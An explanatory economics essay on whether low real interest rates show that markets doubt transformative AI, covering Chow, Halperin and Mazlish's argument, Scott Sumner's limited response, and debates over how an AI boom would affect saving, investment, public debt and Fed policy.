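# Scott Sumner on AI and Real Interest Rates: His Response to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

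## The argument that low real interest rates show markets do not expect transformative AI

Scott Sumner is an American monetary economist who writes the blog *The Money Illusion*. He became known for arguing that central banks should target nominal GDP, the total spending on what an economy produces, and he has long argued that financial markets are very hard to outguess. Using the bond market to predict the future of artificial intelligence (AI) involves both subjects, since it depends on what moves interest rates and on how far anyone should trust market prices.

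Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*, which they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence and "EMH" for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect public information. Some people in the effective altruism community expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within a decade or so. *AGI and the EMH* argued that long-term real interest rates, which were low at the time, would have been high if investors had expected the same.

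Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of either aligned or unaligned AI should raise real interest rates. They use "aligned" to mean AI that speeds up economic growth enormously and "unaligned" to mean AI that causes human extinction.

### Why either kind of AI would raise rates

A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year and people expect 3% inflation, the real rate is about 2%. Many governments also sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields approximate real rates directly.

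Expecting transformative AI would affect interest rates by changing how much people save. Most people prefer a steady standard of living, so they save less when they expect to be richer later and more when they expect to be poorer. Economists call this consumption smoothing. Someone certain to inherit a fortune next year has little reason to save now. If nearly everyone expected a fortune, few people would lend, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings.

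The Ramsey rule puts this in a formula:

r = rho + sigma × g

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, rho is impatience (including the risk of dying before the money comes back), g is expected growth, and sigma measures how strongly people want to smooth their consumption. Each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by sigma percentage points. Sigma is the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. People who move it readily need only a small rise in rates to accept uneven consumption, so when the elasticity is high, expected growth raises rates by less.

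Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set sigma at 1 and rho at 1%, so growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. For aligned AI, they use the researcher Tom Davidson's definition of "explosive growth", which is at least 30% a year. At 30% growth, the rule gives a real rate of 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in their data.

The risk of extinction raises real interest rates by raising rho. Suppose you believe that humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. At a real rate of 0%, borrowing $10 today costs you only $5 in expectation, because there is a 50% chance that you won't be alive to repay it. You and everyone who shared your belief would want to borrow. The expected repayment equals the $10 you borrowed only at a rate of 100%, when you would owe $20 if you survived. By the same arithmetic, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage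 point to the rate at which people want neither to borrow nor to save.

This symmetry is the main reason Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look at bonds rather than the share prices of AI companies. Extinction would make shares worthless, while aligned AI might make them rise sharply, so a flat share price could hide investors' strong beliefs in both outcomes. Even if AI is aligned, the effect on share prices is unclear, because the higher interest rates that come with fast growth reduce the present value of future profits.

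### What the model predicts when the timing is uncertain

Because 30% growth is uncertain, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a version of the rule that allows for doubt about when transformative AI arrives and whether it is aligned. For the timing, they used forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computing power would match that of the human brain. The chance of transformative AI arriving is 2% each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They put the chance that the AI is unaligned at 15%, a median estimate from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Growth is 1.8% until AI arrives, then rises to 30% if the AI is aligned. If it is unaligned, humanity goes extinct.

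These inputs give a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It averaged 0.7% over that year and was below zero as late as March. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%.

The model is clearly too high even with AI left out, 2.8% against 1.6%. The authors call this a known failing of such simple models, which omit precautionary saving among other things, and they rest their case on the gap of about three points that AI opens up. That gap depends heavily on the timeline:

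| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

These additions are close to the average yearly chance that AI arrives. Cotra's figures average a little over 3% a year over thirty years, and a 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year. They are close because, in the model, a bond becomes nearly useless to its owner once AI arrives, whether the AI is aligned or misaligned. After a decade of 30% growth, people consume almost fourteen times as much as before, and with sigma at 1 an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth of what it was. Lenders therefore treat the arrival of AI much as they would treat a default, and ask for roughly one percentage point of interest per point of yearly risk. For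 the same reason, moving the odds of misalignment from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The argument is therefore much stronger against short timelines than against moderate ones, because a rise of 13 points would be obvious in the bond market, while a rise of one point could easily go unnoticed. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin gave the US 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. That is about 1.15 points above the level at the end of 2022, roughly what the model would add for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation were the more likely cause of the rise since the pandemic, though he allowed that borrowing to build data centers was probably already pushing rates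 up. He also said that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

The argument does not cover milder AI progress. Seth Benzell, who questions Halperin in a second podcast interview (Benzell and Fradkin, *Basil Halperin*), at first dismissed the post because he could imagine AI automating 60% of jobs while rates stayed low. Halperin persuaded him by pointing out that this was a different scenario. The post concerns growth of 30% a year or extinction, the two outcomes people in San Francisco were predicting.

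### Evidence that real rates follow growth

The theory would be of little use if real interest rates had been unrelated to growth in the past. This is hard to check because most bonds in history were not linked to inflation, so researchers have had to estimate what inflation people expected at the time. In their 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish avoided this problem by using inflation-linked bonds from the United States (since 1999), Britain (since 1985), Australia (since 1995) and Canada (since 1991). They plotted each year's yield against the country's growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They also found a similar relationship between nominal rates and nominal growth using ordinary bonds from 39 countries, going back to 1954, but they treat this as weaker support.

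Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledge that this evidence is rough. Their post contains no formal tests. The ten-year periods overlap and growth in the four countries moves together, so there are far fewer independent observations than dots on the chart. Ageing populations and longer retirements were also changing interest rates over the same decades, and a correlation does not establish that expected growth caused the higher rates. Taking their fitted line what they call "far too seriously", they find that the US ten-year rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, far below the explosive growth AI might bring.

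The claim about extinction is almost impossible to test directly because there is no record of how the risk has changed over time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish instead cite evidence from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that a shorter future weakens the motive to invest, but they concern individuals, who may still save for their children when they expect to die, whereas extinction would leave no heirs.

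Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later turned the post into an academic paper with more systematic evidence on growth. The November 2023 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used surveys of professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for growth and inflation in 89 countries. These allowed a comparison of interest rates with the growth that people expected at the time, which is what the theory is about, as well as with the growth that followed. The paper also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk.

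In all twelve variants of their preferred tests, a country's real rate rose when its expected growth rose. The estimated slope, which corresponds to sigma in the Ramsey rule as written above, ranged from about 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. The worked example assumes a slope of 1, which matches one estimate (0.99), but most of the others are well below it. At a slope of 0.53, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate instead of 28. That would still be far beyond anything on record, so the lower slope reduces the predicted increase more than it weakens the conclusion.

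Two features of the data are more worrying. Changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. And to limit the effect of outliers, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish dropped cases where expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point from one survey to the next. The slope therefore comes from small revisions to ordinary forecasts, but the argument requires extrapolating it to a change of 28 percentage points.

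Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's wording also makes the causal link between growth expectations and real interest rates sound more settled than it is. They planned to test it with patent announcements, which raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The abstract of the November 2023 version already says that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, but the part on patent announcements reads only "In progress". The December 2024 abstract, which appears in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), makes the same causal claim. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, describe the 2026 version more cautiously, as finding that medium-term real rates correlate positively with both expected and realized growth across countries.

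As Andrews and Farboodi note, this contrasts with several earlier studies, which found a modest or even negative relation. Those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The horizon matters because a central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy for a while, so high real rates can coincide with low growth over a year or two. Over a decade or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on rates should be visible. Chow and colleagues therefore use rates of ten years and longer.

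### Two ways to read low rates

Even if the theory is right, low rates show only that investors do not expect transformative AI. Using those rates as a forecast also requires trusting investors' judgment, and the efficient market hypothesis offers a reason to do so. It holds that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. A price can still turn out to be wrong, but nobody can know beforehand whether it is too high or too low.

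Chow, Halperin and Mazlish take market efficiency as a reasonable starting point and offer examples in its favor. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, stock prices seem to have pointed to the firm responsible before any official finding. Shares of lithium producers rose 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests became public, and in 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used that rise to work out that the bomb used lithium. In both cases, however, somebody already knew the fact. Forecasting a technology thirty years ahead is a different task, and the paper lists tests of long-range market forecasts as work still to be done. It also acknowledges what the economist Eugene Fama called the joint hypothesis problem, which is that anyone who compares a price with its "correct" value is testing both the market and the theory of correct prices. If real rates look too low for a world about to get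 transformative AI, either investors or the Ramsey rule may be wrong.

Assuming the theory is correct, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish see two possibilities. One is that markets are right and timelines are long. In that case, bond prices are strong evidence against transformative AI within ten years, and they don't indicate a high probability of it even within 30 to 50 years. The authors call this the best outside evidence available on timelines, but advise readers to treat it as one model among several.

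The other possibility is that markets are wrong, in which case anyone confident of short timelines could make a lot of money. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so such an investor can bet against long-term government bonds and profit when others come to share that view. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish roughly estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of US Treasury bonds alone by about $1 trillion. The bet can fail even if the belief behind it is correct, since rates may fall first and force the investor to close the position, or unaligned AI may arrive so suddenly that prices never adjust. Borrowing avoids the second danger. Someone who expects either riches or extinction can take out a long loan at today's low rate and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety research, and will benefit even if market rates never rise.

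## What Sumner accepts, rejects and has changed his mind about

Sumner's one known direct comment on the argument is in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, a post of 10 May 2026 on his current blog, *The Pursuit of Happiness*. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had made the argument more than three years earlier. Between January 2023 and August 2025, Sumner published several hundred posts on another blog, EconLog, but none of their titles mentions the argument.

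The May post comments on Halperin's March interview with the economist David Beckworth, and much of it is about monetary policy. Sumner wrote only a few sentences of his own on AI and interest rates, between long quotations from Halperin, so readers can easily credit him with more than he said.

### What Sumner endorsed in May 2026

Sumner starts with Halperin's model, in which extremely rapid AI growth would lead to much higher interest rates. The absence of such rates, he writes, "is taken as evidence" that financial markets do not expect explosive growth over the next decade or two. Sumner is reporting Halperin's inference here and doesn't say whether he shares it. The inference is also weaker than a claim that low rates show when transformative AI will arrive. His summary leaves out extinction, the other half of the original argument.

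Sumner then presents Halperin's view. Halperin finds it plausible that the next few years will resemble the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, with a surge in growth and very fast revenue growth at AI companies, but nothing near 30% GDP growth. He thinks a much larger acceleration is possible perhaps 20 years from now, if AI comes close to automating all human labor. Sumner does not object to these claims.

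Some economists have argued that an AI boom might lower interest rates, which could happen if most of the gains went to people who save most of what they receive. Sumner's clearest statement of his own opinion is that he doesn't find the assumptions about income distribution in their models plausible. He names no model and gives no reason. Still, this puts him closer to Halperin on the argument's first premise, that a boom would raise rates.

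Sumner also calls Halperin his favorite young macroeconomist and compares him to the late Bennett McCallum, who proposed targeting nominal GDP around 1980. He thinks both have an excellent sense of which macroeconomic models are plausible, a skill he considers hard to teach. I would not read much support for the AI argument in particular into this praise. Sumner and Halperin both favor nominal GDP targeting, and the comparison with McCallum is mostly about monetary policy. They are also acquainted. In the Mercatus Center interview, Beckworth remembers first coming across Halperin through economics blogs, with Sumner involved in some way.

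Two months later, in *July 2026 links* (2026), Sumner made his own forecast that we will not see double-digit growth in real GDP. His reason, which doesn't involve bond prices, is that people naturally overestimate how much a technology will affect jobs and growth, because productivity can rise very fast in sectors like software while vast parts of the economy move "at a snail's pace". For illustration, if a tenth of the economy grew by 50% in a year and the rest by 2%, total output would grow by about 7%.

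This gives Sumner a separate reason to doubt explosive growth, which would hold even if bond prices contained no information about AI. It is also compatible with a large rise in interest rates. With the same inputs that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use, growth of 8% a year would imply a real rate of 9%, far above anything in their data.

### Why faster growth may not solve the debt problem

Sumner reports changing his mind only about public debt. He once thought AI might solve America's debt problem, and he now praises Halperin for pushing back against that view. Sumner (2024), in *Are we moving toward fiscal dominance?*, called current US fiscal policy "highly irresponsible" and saw some risk that government borrowing would eventually dictate monetary policy.

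Faster growth could make government debt easier to pay off, because it brings in more tax revenue and makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy. But Halperin, whom Sumner quotes, argues that faster growth also raises the interest rate on new debt. The average US Treasury security matures in about six years, so the government must keep replacing old debt at current market rates. If growth and interest rates rise one for one, as Halperin says his estimates roughly suggest, new debt becomes no easier or harder to pay off.

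A made-up example shows how much of the hopeful view still holds. A government owes one year's GDP. Its taxes cover all its spending except interest (a balanced primary budget), and it borrows to pay the interest. Growth and the interest rate are both 2% after inflation, so debt and GDP grow at the same pace and the debt stays at 100% of GDP.

Now AI raises growth to 5% permanently, while inflation stays the same. The rate on new debt also jumps to 5%, but the old bonds keep paying 2% until they mature. The government refinances a sixth of the original debt at the end of each year. In the first year all of the debt is still cheap, and the ratio of debt to GDP falls to about 97%. Each year after that the ratio falls by less, because less of the cheap debt remains. By the end of the sixth year the last old bond has matured and the ratio is about 91%. It then stops falling, because debt and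 GDP are both growing at 5%.

The result depends heavily on how far rates rise:

| Years after growth rises to 5% | Debt if new borrowing costs 2% | Debt if it costs 3.6% | Debt if it costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of GDP | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| 20 | 56% | 72% | 91% |
| 30 | 42% | 63% | 91% |

The middle case uses the average slope of 0.53 from the November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues instead of a slope of one. This choice matters a great deal for the debt, though it hardly mattered for transformative AI. With the lower slope, growth stays above the interest rate and the debt ratio keeps shrinking for decades, so the view Sumner gave up would be at least partly right. Halperin's objection is therefore less secure than his argument about AI timelines, even though both depend on the same relationship.

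The example also assumes that government spending keeps pace with tax revenue. If a boom raised revenue above spending, the government would run a primary surplus. When growth and interest rates are equal, whether at 2% or 5%, a primary surplus of 1% of GDP lowers the debt ratio by about one percentage point a year, and a primary deficit of 3% raises it by three points. So AI could still help through the budget if the government didn't spend all the extra revenue.

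Even the nine-point gain depends on investors who bought bonds at 2% without seeing the boom coming, and it comes at their expense. If they had expected the boom, they would have demanded a higher yield from the start.

Nominal GDP targeting, the policy that Sumner and Halperin both favor, could remove the gain altogether. Say the central bank keeps total spending growing at 4% a year. Before the boom, that means 2% real growth and 2% inflation, and bonds pay 4% in ordinary money. When real growth rises to 5%, prices have to fall by 1% a year to keep spending on target. A real rate of 5% then still means 4% in ordinary money, the same as on the old bonds. Debt and nominal GDP both grow at 4%, just as before, and the ratio never moves. (The government would still gain on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments would fall along with prices.)

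Some investors still hold something close to Sumner's former view. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the investment firm PIMCO, suggests that AI may lower neutral rates over the medium term, partly through "improved fiscal expectations", even as it raises long-run growth. The neutral rate is the short-term real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If PIMCO is right, the government would get both faster growth and cheaper borrowing, and its debt ratio would fall faster than in any column of the table. PIMCO and Sumner thus differ about debt mostly because they differ about interest rates.

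### What Sumner thinks market prices show

To forecast a boom from interest rates, you have to trust the bond market as well as accept that a boom would raise rates. Sumner has defended market efficiency for years, though with exceptions. In a 2009 comment on the economics site Econlib, he called it "a good baseline assumption", especially when many different markets point in the same direction. He also conceded that the 1987 stock market crash was perhaps the best argument he had seen against it, and listed the 2006 housing bubble as another apparent failure.

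By August 2023 Sumner sounded less accommodating. In Econlib's *99 lead balloons*, he imagines someone who put $30 into Bitcoin early on and $30 into each of 99 other speculative assets that failed. Within ten years, the Bitcoin alone would have turned the $3,000 into nearly $30,000. A skeptic who called all 100 assets bubbles would have been right about 99 of them but missed a tenfold return. He concludes that claims about bubbles are meaningless, because in an efficient market most assets that could rise a thousandfold will fall sharply.

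Sumner's example is about Bitcoin, but the same logic is useful for interpreting interest rates. A price averages over many possible futures. If transformative AI arrived in 2040, that alone would not show that bond investors had been foolish in 2026, because they might have given it a 20% chance and priced bonds accordingly.

Sumner also defends market efficiency on practical grounds. In *Chesterton's Fence and stock prices*, he argues that looking at supposed bubbles is the wrong way to judge the theory, and asks which rival models are useful to an investor. He tells doubters to bet against a stock they think is overvalued, buy one they think is undervalued, or agree that markets are efficient. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put much the same challenge to people with short AI timelines.

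You can trust a price without knowing why it moved, and Sumner is well known for warning against "reasoning from a price change". He used a version of the warning as the title of *Never reason from an interest rate change* (2012). His July 2026 post uses housing as an example. Home prices can rise because zoning rules restrict building, which makes a country poorer, or because free trade and skilled immigration make it richer. You can't tell which happened just from knowing that prices rose.

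Interest rates are ambiguous in the same way. Mabry (2015), in *The Grumpy Economist's Description of the Current World of Money and Banking*, summarizes a podcast interview in which Sumner explained that low rates need not encourage investment if weak demand caused them. High rates don't show that monetary policy is tight, either. In his 2024 post on fiscal dominance, Sumner writes that the Federal Reserve's power lies in the gap between its target rate and the natural, or neutral, rate. If an AI boom raised the neutral rate to 7%, a 6% target would look tight by recent standards but would still stimulate the economy.

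This warning applies to anyone who concludes from the rise in the US 30-year real rate since 2022 that investors have started to believe in transformative AI. Monetary policy or heavier government borrowing could have produced the same rise. The argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish is less exposed to this problem, because it starts with a cause, expected growth, and works out what rates would follow. But it works only if nothing else is holding rates down by a similar amount, and an ageing population that saves more could fully offset a rise of one percentage point.

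Sumner has also written about a problem with forecasts that is separate from whether markets are efficient. In *AI control and monetary policy* (Econlib, 17 August 2023), he starts from AI researcher Gary Marcus's suspicion that developers train AI systems on the mistakes that critics publish, which makes the flaws hard to study. Sumner thinks economic forecasters, unlike weather forecasters, face a similar problem, because the Fed reads their forecasts and tries to prevent the recessions they predict.

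Sumner separates this argument from the efficient market hypothesis, because the Fed would make forecasting difficult even if markets were inefficient. Wages adjust slowly, so labor markets are not efficient in the way financial markets are, and without the Fed it should be possible to predict movements in output. He suggests that economists should be worse at forecasting now than they were 120 years ago, before the Fed's actions could make their forecasts wrong.

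The post does not discuss whether bond prices can forecast AI, but by its logic this problem should affect a forecast of AI-driven growth less than a forecast of recession. The Fed can loosen policy in response to a fall in spending, but it cannot decide whether a machine will be able to do most human work.

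## Whether an AI boom would raise or lower real interest rates

The real interest rate balances saving and investment. If people want to save more than firms want to invest, lenders compete for borrowers, and the rate falls until the two amounts match. In the opposite case, the rate rises. An AI boom would probably change both amounts, so its effect on rates depends on which one grows more.

### Why a boom would push rates up

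Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue mainly that people who expect to be richer later save less now, which raises real interest rates. Investment also pushes rates up. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin calls the supply of saving the introductory version of the theory and adds that firms' demand for capital matters too. His example is a bond of about $27 billion from Meta, one of the companies borrowing heavily to build data centers.

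The economist Tyler Cowen made the investment argument in a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?* He expects a boom to require huge spending on chips, data centers and power plants. AI could also create investment opportunities outside computing. For example, if it made desalination cheap, developers could build on dry land in California or Saudi Arabia. Cowen thinks rates could stay higher for several decades, until the wealth AI creates has replenished the supply of savings.

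A year earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?*, Cowen was less convinced. He argued that investors don't capture most of the gains from fundamental inventions, using Gutenberg as an example, and that real returns seem to have drifted down for centuries despite bursts of productivity. The first point weakens the investment argument more than the saving argument. If AI benefits the public through cheaper goods and services, most people will still expect to be richer and so have less reason to save.

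AI investment is already large. Horwich (2026) reports in the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that the five biggest investors in data centers spent $200 billion in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because the shares going to housing and other construction have fallen.

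That flat total is hard to interpret. If people save no more than before, new data centers have to displace other investment, and a higher interest rate is one way this happens. But the Federal Reserve has also kept rates high to fight inflation, and those rates would depress housing even without AI.

Evidence from bank loans suggests that companies involved in the AI buildout don't respond much to borrowing costs. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) compares borrowers at the same large US banks from early 2023 onward. Credit for investment grew about 6% more for industries that supply the buildout than for other borrowers, even though the interest rates on their loans rose 0.4 percentage points more. If AI firms keep borrowing as rates rise, other borrowers have to do most of the cutting back, and rates have to rise further to make them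 do it.

### When the gains go to people who save them

An AI boom could lower real interest rates if it made a small group very rich while most workers gained little or lost their jobs. The wealthy usually save a larger share of their income than other people do. If they received most of the gains, they might want to save more than firms wanted to invest, and the interest rate would have to fall.

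An essay by Citrini that went viral in February 2026 told an extreme version of this story, in which companies replace white-collar workers with AI and consumer spending collapses. Halperin was unconvinced, because the income from production has to go to someone, and somebody has to buy what the economy produces. The economist Alex Imas tried to build formal models of the story, which Beckworth summarized in the interview. In one, AI shifts a large amount of income from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of each extra dollar, so demand can collapse. In terms of saving and investment, the interest rate has not fallen far enough for firms to borrow everything the owners want to save. Beckworth said Imas himself considered the assumptions extreme.

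Some Fed economists take a milder version seriously. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), Fed governor Lisa Cook said that rising inequality could lower the neutral rate if well-off consumers received a larger share of income. In Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed warned that consumption may be weaker than expected if the workers who benefit from AI save more than the ones it displaces.

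A textbook growth model with fixed saving rates shows how far this effect could go. Suppose workers spend everything they earn, while owners receive 40% of all income and save half of it, no matter how rich they expect to become. The economy then saves 20% of its output. Buildings and machines lose 5% of their value each year through wear, and firms pay 30% of output to use them.

In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output, so saving has to pay for both growth and wear. The real return on capital is then:

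r = 0.3 × (g + d) / s − d

Here g is growth, d is wear and s is the share of output saved. With growth of 2%, the return is 5.5%. (A safe government bond would pay less than this, but its yield should move in the same direction.)

Now suppose that AI moves a fifth of all income from workers to owners, in the form of profits from patents and market power. Owners receive 60% of income and the economy saves 30% of its output. If growth stays at 2%, the return on capital falls from 5.5% to 2%. Faster growth pushes it back up:

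| Growth per year | Return if owners receive 40% of income | Return if owners receive 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 47.5% | 30% |

So even this large shift in income would only offset a rise in growth from 2% to 5.5%. That could cancel the effect of a boom like the late 1990s, but not of explosive growth. At 30% growth, growth plus depreciation would be five times its starting level. To keep the return at 5.5%, saving would also have to rise fivefold, to all of the economy's output, leaving nothing for consumption.

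Long-term rates would also rise before the boom arrived. An investor who expects to earn 30% a year once the boom begins will not lend for thirty years at 2%, even if people's expectations never affect how much they save.

The model depends on two assumptions about where the money goes, one of which is that owners receive their extra income as profits from market power. If firms instead paid that income for the use of buildings and machines, raising those payments from 30% to 50% of output, the return would rise to 6.7% even with growth of 2%.

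The second assumption is that AI doesn't make capital much less important. Fed chair Kevin Warsh asked in *In Our Time* (2026) whether future AI systems will need even more capital or will help find a "capital-light solution". In the example, with 30% growth and the higher saving rate, the return would stay at 5.5% only if payments for buildings and machines fell from 30% to 9% of output.

### Whose saving matters

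Sumner finds the income-distribution assumptions behind predictions of lower rates implausible, though he doesn't say which ones. The most questionable may be that owners save a fixed share of their income. Under consumption smoothing, an owner who expects a fortune should save less today. Wealthy investors also have the most influence on bond prices. If they expect to receive most of the gains, they have the strongest reason to save less, so concentrated gains would *raise* rates.

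A Chicago Fed model supports part of this reply. In *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026), expectations of faster productivity growth raise the neutral rate even when 99% of consumers live paycheck to paycheck and cannot save or borrow, because the remaining 1% set the rate. This shows that a few forward-looking savers can be enough, but not that wealthy people behave this way. Many may save from habit, for status or for their heirs, and pointing out that they are wealthy doesn't refute a model with those motives.

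Recent experience gives some support to both sides. US share prices rose 80% between November 2022 and July 2026, and the richest 10% of households own almost 90% of stock and mutual fund holdings. McKay, an economist interviewed by Horwich, estimates that people spend about three cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth, which adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption. AI has therefore made wealthy people spend more even before most of the expected profits exist. But they spend only a small fraction of their extra wealth, and McKay doubts that many households expect a richer economy to make them richer.

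The other possible reply is that growth of 30% a year would be so large that almost everyone would benefit, even if the gains stayed concentrated. Halperin hopes that institutions would share out some of the "bonanza", but he also calls redistribution a really hard problem and says he has no clear picture of how it would happen. That hope does not rebut a model that assumes the gains stay concentrated, so the size of the growth is the better reply.

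Models with unequal gains can also imply higher rates. In another of Imas's models, people save out of their wages, so when AI reduces wages, saving falls and the capital stock shrinks. An income shift lowers rates only if it moves money from people who would have spent it to people who save it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses different saving rates for different kinds of income to examine whether automation can finance its own expansion. If it does, much of the owners' extra saving will go into new machines, leaving less to push rates down.

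### How fear of losing a job affects saving

Workers who are unsure of their future income save extra as protection, which economists call precautionary saving. This can lower interest rates even when everyone expects the economy to grow rapidly.

A hypothetical worker earns $100,000 and has no other wealth. Next year, the worker has a 90% chance of earning $130,000 and a 10% chance of losing the job to AI and earning $20,000. Expected income rises to $119,000. If that 19% growth were certain, the Ramsey rule with sigma at 1 and no impatience would give a real rate of 19%.

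But if the worker's income fell to $20,000, an extra dollar would be worth five times as much to them as it is today. Averaged with the 90% chance that things go well, a dollar next year is worth about 1.19 times a dollar now. The fairly small chance of disaster therefore outweighs the effect of the large expected raise, and the worker would want to save at any real rate above −16%.

This is the strongest argument for lower rates because it uses the same theory as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. But it assumes that the worker bears the whole risk. Unemployment benefits, a working spouse or existing savings would make the bad outcome less severe. People with large portfolios, who hold most of the money, can also lose a salary without cutting their spending by 80%.

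There is little sign of precautionary saving so far. Horwich reports that the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI became widely known and is now near historic lows. Saving could rise if layoffs spread.

Saving out of fear also doesn't guarantee that an economy will have plenty of capital. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) built a model in which households save in case their skills lose value. In its pessimistic scenario, automation makes low-skilled work scarcer and retraining harder, existing equipment becomes obsolete faster, and only some of the profits go to domestic households. Consumption and capital are both lower than in an economy without automation. The effect on the return to capital is unclear because scarcer capital earns more, but more of those earnings must go to replacing obsolete equipment.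 Bayraktar describes this scenario as a stress test rather than a central estimate, and more favorable assumptions produce higher output and more capital.

### Whether new products keep money valuable

All the arguments for less saving assume that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Nicholas Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also brings new and better products. If a dollar can buy much better things in the future, people may want to save more now, and falling interest rates could be a sign that advanced AI is coming.

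Decker's example is television, which has become both cheaper and better. The example is weaker than the general point because, if statisticians count better quality as a fall in price, it appears in the data as ordinary economic growth. Payments on inflation-linked bonds then fall along with the price index, and the Ramsey rule works as before.

The objection is more serious for things that no amount of money can buy today. Suppose AI leads to a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a person's life, at a price of $500,000. Someone who has $400,000 at that point might value another $100,000 far more than they do now, even if they are much richer by then. But if the treatment soon became cheap, people would not need to save for it, and their extra money would again go to less urgent uses.

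The usual reply is that new products have been arriving for centuries and have made extra income more valuable than it would otherwise have been, but people still value an extra dollar less as they get richer. The estimates by Chow and colleagues fit this reply. Their average slope of 0.53 comes from actual economies where new products kept appearing, so it already includes whatever effect those products had on saving.

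New products could still have a larger effect during an AI boom than they did in the past. One way to include them is to subtract a term from the Ramsey rule:

r = rho + sigma × g − n

Here n is how fast new products raise the value of an extra dollar for someone whose spending stays the same. With sigma at 1, an n of 2% cancels the effect of 2% growth, but 30% growth would require an n of 30% every year. This objection makes it harder to infer exactly what investors believe, but it would take an extraordinary run of new products to keep rates low during explosive growth. The objection doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would be alive to benefit from new products.

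### What the Fed debate is about

The same disagreement became important for monetary policy in 2026, though over much smaller changes in growth. Before he became Fed chair in May, Warsh argued that AI would bring "the most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes". According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, he thought this would let the Fed cut its policy rate, then 3.5% to 3.75%, without causing inflation.

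The economist Paul Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, accepted that AI could reduce costs and inflation. But he argued that the investment needed to achieve this would push up prices and require higher interest rates. He noted that, apart from one emergency, Alan Greenspan's Fed mostly just refrained from raising rates during the technology boom of the 1990s, although Greenspan is often remembered for cutting them.

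Warsh and Krugman are partly talking about different things. Higher productivity lowers production costs, so inflation falls for a while, and the Fed can respond by cutting rates. But the neutral rate, which depends on saving and investment, can rise at the same time. Whether the Fed should raise or cut its policy rate depends on which effect is larger.

The Chicago Fed model adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years and assumes that the central bank follows a Taylor rule, a formula that starts with the neutral rate and adjusts for inflation and for how hard the economy is running. If the extra growth surprises people every year, they have no reason to spend in advance, and the neutral rate stays the same. Inflation falls, and the central bank cuts its rate by about 0.75 percentage points.

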